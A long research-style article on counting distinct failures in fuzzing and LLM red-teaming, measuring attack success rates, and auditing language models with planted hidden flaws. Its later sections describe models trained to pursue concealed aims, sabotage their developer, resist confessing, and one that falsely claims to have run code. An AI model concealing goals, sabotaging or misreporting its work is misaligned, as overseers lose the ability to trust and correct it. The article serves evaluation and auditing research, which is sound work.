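After an oracle flags failures, testers have to work out how many distinct problems caused them. A fuzzer can save thousands of crashing inputs that all trigger one bug, and a red-teaming tool can collect thousands of prompts that all rely on one trick. Counting every input as a separate discovery can make a tool that keeps finding the same problem look better than one that finds more distinct problems.

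### From crashing inputs to bugs

Fuzzers often group crashes by the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. A tool turns the top few functions into a short code (a stack hash) and groups crashes with the same hash. The 2018 survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* lists tools that use the top one, three or five functions, or the whole stack.

The number of functions a tool compares affects how many bugs it counts. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a function called `format` damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, which crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. A tool that compares the top three functions in the stack correctly reports one bug. If it compares four, it reports two bugs, because the fourth function is `f` in some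 stacks and `g` in others. If it compares only two, it merges this bug with any other that damages the text before `prepare` runs. Both errors occur in practice. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes a firmware bug that produced two different stacks because an interrupt arrived at a different moment, and two separate bugs that a tool could merge because they damaged the same variable.

AFL groups crashes by coverage instead. It counts a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crash took, or missed an edge that every earlier crash took. A single bug that the program can reach by two routes therefore counts twice.

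Testers also shrink crashing inputs, which makes the cause easier to see. A minimiser deletes a chunk of the input and runs the program again. If the program still crashes, the tool keeps the shorter input. If not, it restores the chunk and tries another, moving to smaller chunks as it goes. Suppose a program crashes on any file that contains a percent sign, and the fuzzer finds a 1,000-byte file containing one. Each halving of the file takes at most two runs, so about 20 runs will leave only the percent sign. If another large file shrinks to the same character, it probably triggers the same bug.

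The most reliable way to tell whether two crashing inputs share a bug is to check whether one fix stops both crashes. Klees and colleagues applied this test to `cxxfilt`, a small utility that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. AFL and AFLFast had found 57,142 crashing inputs that counted as unique under AFL's rule. The researchers ran all of them on 812 versions of the program and noted which change stopped each crash. They used sanitizers to check that a change had not merely hidden the error, and they split one large update into five separate fixes.

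Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the inputs. AFL's rule had counted 57,044 unique crashes for these nine bugs, and stack hashing counted 595. Stack hashing could also lose bugs, because about 16% of the hashes occurred with more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both had hashes that also occurred with other bugs, so a tester who kept one input per hash might have discarded both. Three of the nine bugs produced 98% of the inputs. Every run found those three, but no run found all nine.

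Newer methods count distinct bugs much more accurately. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn stack traces and sanitizer reports into embeddings, then clusters them. On more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs with 50 known bugs, GPTrace produced 75 groups. Stack hashing produced 1,213, including 825 for a single program with eight bugs. However, the number of groups can be correct even when some inputs are in the wrong group. For one program with six bugs, GPTrace found six groups, but about 15% of the inputs were in a group made up mostly of inputs that triggered a different bug.

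Patches can't always be used to tell bugs apart either. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* that a patch that fixes exactly one bug can be hard to obtain. They also found that small changes in the rules for sorting crashes could substantially change a fuzzer's measured performance. Only five of the 14 papers they reviewed described their sorting method well enough for someone else to repeat it.

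### How comparisons of fuzzers go wrong

Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers and found evaluation problems in every one. To see if the problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, usually running each tool at least 30 times per setup. The table shows the median number of crashes on one program, `nm`, as counted by AFL's rule.

| Starting input | Running time | AFL | AFLFast |
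|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| One valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Three valid files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three valid files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

A researcher could honestly report that AFLFast is nearly three times as good as AFL, about equal to it, or worse. Single runs were even less reliable. With the empty file, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashes and one run of AFLFast found about 800, although AFLFast had the higher median. Yet 17 of the 32 papers did not report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues believe most of these used only one.

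Counting bugs instead of crashes also weakened the evidence that AFLFast outperforms AFL. On `cxxfilt`, AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

Researchers have followed some of the advice on evaluating fuzzers. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023. In most of the papers, experiments lasted about a day or longer, as Klees and colleagues had recommended. But 63% used no statistical test, 55% ran fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, and half did not disclose their seeds.

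A statistical test doesn't help much if there are too few runs. The usual choice, the Mann-Whitney U test, uses only the ranks of the results. With three runs of each tool, there are 20 ways to divide the ranks between the tools, and in two of them every run of one tool beats every run of the other. Even the clearest possible win would occur by chance 10% of the time, so three runs per tool can never meet the usual 5% standard.

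Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for excessive memory use, produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but it found three bugs while AFL found four. DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose its mutations. When the researchers replaced that algorithm with random choice, they found no statistically significant difference in coverage.

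### What counts as one failure in a language model

Red-teaming papers rarely report how many distinct failures they found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) is an exception, reporting "unique validated vulnerabilities" per unit of time. It measures novelty by how far a vulnerability is from known seeds and published attack patterns, although a prompt can look new and still exploit an old weakness.

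Suppose a red team finds six prompts that work:

| Prompt | Request | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | Story about a bank clerk |
| 2 | Fraud | The same story with two words changed |
| 3 | Burglary | Story about a locksmith |
| 4 | Fraud | Slang |
| 5 | Burglary | Slang |
| 6 | Burglary | Welsh |

Grouping by wording gives five failures, because only prompts 1 and 2 are near-copies. Grouping by harm gives two, fraud and burglary. Grouping by cause gives three if the model has separate weaknesses for fiction, slang and Welsh. But slang and Welsh may both work because the developer trained refusals mostly on standard English. In that case there are only two causes, and they don't match the two harms.

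A policy team may want a list of the distinct harms, while the people who retrain the model need to know the causes. Distinct wordings are the easiest to count but probably the least informative, since a tool can raise that count just by paraphrasing. The count also depends on the clustering rule. Shelar and Desell's two measures of similarity, for example, produced very different numbers of species.

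The rule that Klees and colleagues use suggests another definition, under which prompts belong to the same failure if one repair stops them all. A developer could retrain a copy of the model on one group of prompts and see which other groups stop working. This would take a lot of compute, and the answer would depend on the amount of retraining, because too much might make the model refuse almost anything. Retraining has no obvious equivalent of a good software patch, which changes only a few lines.

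### One set of results, several success rates

Most papers report an attack success rate instead of counting distinct failures, but this rate also depends on how one counts. Suppose a tool makes four attempts at each of five requests, and two judges read the replies. "Both" means that both judges call the reply harmful, and "lenient" means that only the judge with the lower threshold for harm does.

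| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Both | – | Both |
| B | – | Lenient | – | Both |
| C | – | – | Lenient | – |
| D | – | – | – | – |
| E | Lenient | – | – | – |

These 20 replies give the following rates:

| What the rate measures | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
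| Share of requests that succeed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Share of requests that succeed at least once | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The attack success rate could be anything from 20% to 80%, and all six figures are correct.

Retries have the largest effect when the tool makes many of them. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

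1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, this is 1% for one attempt and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took the number 392 from a published comparison that reported a success rate on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request and sent the most promising one to the judge. GCG used 500 steps to optimise its prompt but sampled only one reply. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

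Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often retries succeed without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly random. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request. The best method reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but simple repetition is clearly a strong baseline.

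Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported especially high success rates for political requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of those ten.

The average success rate alone isn't enough to correct for retries. One model might fail 10% of the time on every request, while another always fails on a tenth of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, attacks on either model succeed 10% of the time. With ten attempts, the success rate rises to 65% for the first model and stays at 10% for the second. Papers should therefore publish the results for each request, or at least a curve of success rate against the number of attempts.

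Counting success over many attempts and counting it on the first attempt are both valid. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, while the first attempt matters more if the provider quickly blocks suspicious accounts. It is a mistake to compare one tool's best result from many attempts with another tool's result from a single attempt.

### Other unequal comparisons

Equal budgets are hard to define. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that GCG's default settings take 256,000 forward passes through the model per request, plus 500 backward passes for the gradients, but only one finished reply. PAIR requests up to 60 replies from the target and 60 from its attacker model. At 500 tokens each, that comes to 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge. PAIR therefore uses less computation than GCG but more replies. Which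 measure matters depends on whether the tester is paying for hardware or trying to avoid notice.

Small differences in setup can also look like progress. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, forbidden-character filter and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system message lowered it to 47%. If a new attack beats GCG by ten points, the whole difference may come from such details.

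The number of requests also limits precision. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Common test sets have 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them.

A comparison of two tools can be unfair even when both use the same judge, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge wrongly flags more of one model's good replies and misses more of the other's bad ones. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changing only the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared a judge that looks for refusal phrases with three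 language-model judges and found that their agreement was barely better than chance.

These criticisms apply to rates and rankings. A single harmful reply that a person has checked still proves that the model can fail.

### Replaying a failure

A crashing input is valuable partly because a developer can run it again to reproduce the failure. This usually works, although Herter and colleagues could not reproduce any crashes for four of the 54 bugs in their collection. With a language model, the same prompt can produce a harmful reply one time and a refusal the next, because the model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed.

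Testers can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token. Beyer and colleagues report that most robustness studies do this, and warn that it makes models look safer than they are. A model that refuses under this setting may still sometimes give harmful replies in normal use.

Reproducibility is better measured as a rate, by replaying each successful prompt many times. This is especially important when a tool searches through many prompts. If it tries 1,000 prompts that each have a 1% chance of success, it will report about ten successes, and nearly all of those will fail when replayed once. They do reveal a weakness, but they are no more likely to succeed on the next try than the roughly 990 prompts the tool discarded.

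Randomness also complicates shrinking a prompt. Suppose a prompt works 30% of the time and a minimiser deletes a sentence that makes no difference. If it tests the shorter prompt once, it will wrongly restore the sentence 70% of the time. If it collects five replies and restores the sentence only when all five fail, the chance of that mistake falls to 17%. A deletion can also change the request, so someone has to check that the request is still harmful.

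The same problem arises when checking a repair. If a prompt used to work 20% of the time, it takes 14 refusals in a row before the chance of getting them all from an unchanged model falls below 5%. For a prompt that used to work 5% of the time, it takes 59 refusals.

### Repair by patch and by retraining

When a program crashes because an input is too long, a developer can add a length check that stops all such inputs, including those the fuzzer never tried. Patches can be incomplete or cause new bugs, but the developer can read the changed lines and work out which inputs they affect.

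Retraining changes numbers throughout the model, and nobody can read off which prompts it will affect. The developer has to find out by testing:

| What retraining fixed | The prompts already found | New prompts of the same kind | Other kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Still work | Still work | Still work |
| The wording | Fail | Still work | Still work |
| The class of attack | Fail | Fail | Still work |
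| A broader weakness | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Llama 2 model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained falls between the second and third rows. It resisted prompts from grids it had not seen, so it had learned more than exact wording, but a new search still succeeded 39% of the time. Some of the new prompts may exploit what remains of the old weaknesses, and others may exploit weaknesses the first search missed. The success rate doesn't show how many of each there are, which is a practical reason to want a better way of counting failures.

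R2D2, a model that researchers trained to resist GCG, is closer to the third row. Beyer and colleagues report that it also resists AutoDAN fairly well, but PAIR still works on it. GCG and AutoDAN try to make the model begin its response with a particular phrase, whereas PAIR relies much less on one. R2D2 seems to have learned to resist attacks that aim for such a phrase, and a test that used only those attacks would have made the repair look much more general than it is.

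Two experiments on older models are enough reason for a developer to search again after replaying saved prompts, once with the same tool and once with a different kind of tool. The experiments don't show how well retraining works in general.

Defences also need testing on harmless requests. Programmers rerun their existing tests after a patch to check that everything else still works. The equivalent for a chatbot is a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences report results on such questions.

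### A checklist for comparing red-teaming tools

The table adapts the advice of Klees and colleagues and Schloegel and colleagues to red-teaming.

| Advice for fuzzers | Version for red-teaming | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the tool that the new one builds on | Do the same, and also compare with random selection and with repeating the plain request | Small: add the repetition baseline |
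| Run each tool at least ten times and use a statistical test | Repeat the whole search, and replay each successful prompt | Moderate: the target is random as well as the tool |
| Give each tool the same processors and at least 24 hours | Allow the same number of replies from the target, report total computation, and plot success against both | Large: hours alone say little |
| Publish the seeds, give every tool the same ones, and try an empty file | Do the same, with plain requests in place of the empty file | Small: dangerous seeds may need restricted access |
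| Test a range of programs and state their versions | Test several models, and state the version, system message, chat template and sampling settings | Small: there are more settings to record |
| Count known bugs, not "unique" crashes | State the grouping rule, and give counts by wording, harm and, where possible, cause | Large: no patch defines a single failure |
| Confirm crashes on a clean copy of the program | Have people check a sample of verdicts for each tool and each model | Large: the judge's errors can favour one tool |

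Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are expensive to run and that a small test can be enough when the difference between tools is large. If one tool succeeds on 45 of 50 requests and another on 15, with the same number of attempts and a judge that people have checked, testing more requests is unlikely to change the ranking. But if the scores are 28 and 22, the difference could easily be due to chance.

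## Planting known faults to test the testers

A list of successful attacks doesn't show how many weaknesses the search missed. One way to find out is to plant faults and count how many the testers catch. In ordinary software this is called mutation testing, which changes the program but not the tests.

### A mutation score for three lines of code

*Lecture 2*, from a university course on software engineering, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

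```java
if (a < b)
  return a;
return b;
```

The table shows what the original and three mutants, copies with one small change each, return for two calls.

| Version | min(1, 2) | min(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | 2 | 2 |
| Only `return b` is left | 2 | 1 |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | 1 | 1 |

A test that makes only the call min(2, 1) catches one of the three mutants, and a test that makes only the call min(1, 2) catches two. No test can catch the last mutant. `<` and `<=` differ only when the numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which one the function returns. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the total:

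mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The two tests therefore score 50% and 100%. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so on a large program someone has to check the surviving mutants by hand or accept a score that is a little too low.

The score also depends on the oracle. A test that makes both calls but never checks the results has 100% statement coverage and a mutation score of zero.

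Most real bugs are more complicated than a swapped symbol, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The first, from *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues), is that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is close to correct. The second is the coupling effect, which *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes as a tendency for tests that uncover simple errors to uncover much more complex ones too.

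The coupling effect can fail even here. If the programmer compares the numbers' absolute values by mistake, the function still gives the right answer to both calls in the table, so it passes a suite with a perfect mutation score. But for min(−2, 1) it returns 1 instead of −2.

### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compares mutants, which are deliberately planted faults, with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each real fault, the researchers built pairs of test suites that differed by one test, the one that exposed the fault. If mutants are good substitutes, the suite with the extra test should also catch more mutants.

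The extra test caught more mutants for 73% of the faults, partly because it often ran new code, which usually exposes some new mutants whatever the test is for. Among the 258 pairs in which statement coverage stayed the same, the extra test caught more mutants in only 59%, and it caught two more on average.

That left 95 faults with no matching mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation operators could represent 32 of them. The other 63, nearly 18% of all the faults studied, had no obvious operator that could represent them. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm.

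Mutation scores still predicted the detection of real faults better than statement coverage did in four of the five programs. This gives some support to the coverage experiments of Inozemtseva and Holmes, which used planted faults to measure how well tests worked. But all 357 real faults had been noticed, fixed and reproduced with a test, and faults that nobody has noticed may be less like mutants.

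Hand-planted faults may be worse substitutes for real faults than mutants are. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect. According to Just and colleagues, only one of the programs in that study had real faults, and a later study of the same program with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

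An older practice, error seeding, uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones are left. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a version in 1972. If testers find the same share of planted and real bugs, then

real bugs in total ≈ real bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found)

Suppose a manager plants 20 bugs, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The estimate is 30 × 20/15 = 40 real bugs, so 10 remain to be found. But if the real bugs were harder to find and the testers caught only half of them, there were actually 60, and 30 remain.

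In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested planting errors, mainly to train and motivate programmers. He took the idea from an air-defence system that showed fake aircraft to radar operators, and he conceded that nobody could imitate bugs as well as they could imitate aircraft.

### Mutating a neural network

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from training, so planting a fault in one means changing the training or the trained network. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does both. Five of its operators alter the training data by duplicating, mislabelling, deleting or reordering examples, or by adding noise. Three alter the training program by adding a layer, removing one or removing a layer's activation functions. All eight require retraining, so the paper adds eight more operators that edit the trained network directly.

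The usual mutation score doesn't work well here, because a large test set nearly always contains an example that a mutant misclassifies. Ma and colleagues therefore count killed classes rather than killed mutants. A test set "kills" a class in a mutant if the original network classifies some example of that class correctly and the mutant does not. The score is the number of classes killed across all mutants, divided by the number of mutants times the number of classes. If tests kill four of the ten digits in one mutant and seven in another, the score is 11/20, or 55%, whereas the usual score would be 100%.

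But a network can differ from the original without having a fault, because training depends on random starting values and the order of the data. Suppose a network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly. A developer retrains it on the same data in a different order, and the new network is just as accurate overall but gets 30 of those 9,900 wrong, with at least one error for each digit. The tests have then killed all ten classes of a "mutant" that has no fault. Ma and colleagues discard mutants with high error rates, but this one's error rate would be well below the cutoff.

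DeepCrime, a 2021 tool, bases its mutation operators on real faults from deep learning projects. It trains the original and the mutant several times each, and counts the mutant as detected only if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. DeepMetis (2021) uses the mutation score as a search goal, adding inputs to a test set to raise the score.

### Language models with hidden flaws

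The nearest equivalent for language models is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a particular flaw. An auditor who doesn't know the flaw then tries to find it. This is harder than detecting a mutant, because the auditor has to describe the flaw and often has no original model for comparison.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, pleasing the automated scorers used in training, and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the aim. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and a team that knows the answer cannot be tested on the same model again.

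Researchers can repeat an automated audit as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and that running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Much of the gain may come from the extra attempts, since four independent runs at 13% would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures. A different agent, built to look broadly for bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

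Auditors should also get some models with no planted flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent audit three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made the task easier. Two benign models are too few to measure false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly flagged 30% of benign models would pass both about half the time.

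### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on made-up documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

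The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so the success rate doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
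| User sampling, with a helper | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The auditor writes the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The auditor reads conversations from Petri's default seed instructions | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent didn't use them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

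Petri's results show how much the seeds matter. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that give in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Many of the default seeds are about high-stakes sabotage, and the agent often followed those leads instead of exploring for itself.

The planting method also made a large difference. The easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviours. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviours from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

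Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to make a fair test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, filtered the smaller models released with AuditBench by how clearly each showed its behaviour, and ran their tests on seven. A model that rarely shows its planted behaviour is a bit like an equivalent mutant, since an auditor who finds nothing in it may not have missed much. Benchmarks should therefore report how often each model shows its flaw.

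### What the auditors may really be finding

Some tools may succeed by detecting traces of how the fault was planted. One behaviour planted in AuditBench models is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, but user sampling with a helper did in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In user sampling, the model writes a user's message, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic because its training conversations had been full of them. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may not come from such a concentrated set of examples.

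Traces also appear in the model's internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had been given narrow extra training. The difference between each model's activity and the original model's showed what the extra training had been about, even on unrelated text. They concluded that the signal was artificially strong compared with realistic training, and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

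In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the flaw is equally strong. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the behaviour about equally often. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

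| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Any of seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with altered examples built into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learning from the outputs of a model that already had the behaviour | 16.3% |

The method in the second row is one of the seven, and is probably the closest to how a flaw would arise in practice. Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had hoped. It made the behaviour harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as hard in the other four.

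Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the results barely changed. They didn't repeat this for the other two behaviours, and all the models had only about a billion parameters.

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released models that follow a secret rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car. Training them to answer only "yes" or "no" had left some unable to explain a decision, so an auditor who asked for reasons got none. The models' general chat scores had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. A flawed model in real use could probably still explain its decisions.

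This damage doesn't make flaws consistently easier or harder to find. In one set of models, a tool that reads likely words from a model's middle layers recovered more about the planted behaviour when the model was closer to the original. In a new set of medical models, a planted racial bias showed more in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but a planted gender bias showed less in models that had kept more of their chat ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a fixed adjustment can't correct for the damage.

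### From planted flaws to natural ones

The most direct test is to try the same method on both kinds of flaw, as Kane and colleagues did. They train a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour needs less of a push. They divide the result by what full training achieves:

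recovered share = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

In five pairs of small models, one model in each pair had a planted flaw that appeared only when the system prompt said nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish the models in a pair, but limited training could. Limited training also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on.

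The method also worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with fewer parameters than two other models needed. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, the recovered share for this behaviour was 0.64. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large prompt search had not found in the model.

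This is encouraging, but two natural behaviours are a small sample, and other researchers had already found both by prompting. The sample is therefore biased towards faults that people notice, as were the bugs that Just and colleagues collected, which developers had already noticed. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only test for behaviours that someone already suspects.

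Besides the seven planted behaviours, Anthropic's broad red-teaming agent found unplanned ones in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations tended to drift into. So a tool that finds planted flaws can find natural ones too, but nobody knows how many natural flaws this agent missed.

None of these experiments shows that the tool that finds the most planted flaws also finds the most natural ones. Testing this would take a study like Just and colleagues', with many tools, many models and a list of natural flaws that developers later confirmed. The results would probably depend on how researchers planted the flaws, since in AuditBench the tools that worked best on models trained on documents hardly helped with the most difficult models.

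For the same reason, error seeding would give very uncertain estimates for language models. Suppose an auditor has found ten natural flaws in a model. If natural flaws were as easy to find as the planted flaws in AuditBench's easiest group, the formula would give a total of about 19 (10/0.513). If they were as hard to find as those in the hardest group, it would give about 45 (10/0.222). Natural flaws could also be harder to find than either group, and then both estimates would be too low.

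## Deciding when to stop testing

Error seeding can estimate how many faults remain, but only if someone plants faults first. Ecologists make a similar estimate without planting anything. They will always miss some insect species in a rainforest, but they can estimate how many from the insects they catch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing.

### Behaviours seen only once

Böhme treats each test input as a caught insect and each behaviour of the program as a species. The tester decides what counts as a behaviour. It could be the path that execution took, together with whether the program crashed. The estimated chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is

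(number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of inputs tested)

Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented the Good-Turing estimator while working on German naval ciphers, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose 12 behaviours appear once each in 1,000 tests and all the others appear at least twice. The estimated chance that the next test will show a new behaviour is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because any one of the tests, had it been run last, would have shown something new only if its behaviour appeared in no other test, which is true of 12 tests. At that rate, the tester should expect to run about 83 more tests to find another new behaviour.

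If a failing run always counts as a different behaviour from a passing one, 1.2% is also an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. But a tester who has seen no failures can get a tighter limit from a simpler calculation. If at least 0.3% of inputs caused failures, 1,000 independent tests would have at least a 95% chance of finding one, so the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Good-Turing is more useful once the tester has seen some failures and wants to know the chance of a new kind.

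Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The table shows the first day.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

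AFL normally displays only the time since the last new path, which is misleading here. After 24 hours, a tester might have kept testing because AFL had just found a new path, although discoveries had become about ten times rarer.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many behaviours remain unseen. For a large sample, the estimate is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen once and 70 seen twice, so the formula gives 447²/140, or about 1,427 missing paths. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate of missing paths seems to have been about three times too high. It also covered only the paths AFL could reach from its seeds with its mutation operators.

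### When the search learns from its results

The Good-Turing estimator assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes the distribution each time it adds a seed. In the earlier program that crashes only on `bad!`, changing one character of `good` can never cause the crash, but changing one character of `badd` causes it once in 1,024 attempts. Tests based on `good`, however many are run, would therefore reveal nothing about the risk of a crash once `badd` becomes a seed.

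The fuzzer also tends to reduce the number of singletons, the behaviours seen only once. When AFL finds an input with a rare behaviour, it keeps and mutates the input, and many of the mutants behave the same way. The behaviour is then no longer a singleton, so the estimate falls, even though the fuzzer may have just reached a promising part of the program.

Böhme's first experiments suggested that the estimates worked reasonably well for AFL anyway. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in a greybox campaign. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

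*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) mainly corrects a different error, which makes estimates too high. If the species are blocks of code, a single input can enter a new part of the program and run a thousand new blocks. Good-Turing counts that one event as a thousand singletons (species seen only once). In one of the paper's illustrations, 100 runs produce 1,021 singletons, which gives an estimate of 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's method instead counts the runs that contain at least one singleton. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%.

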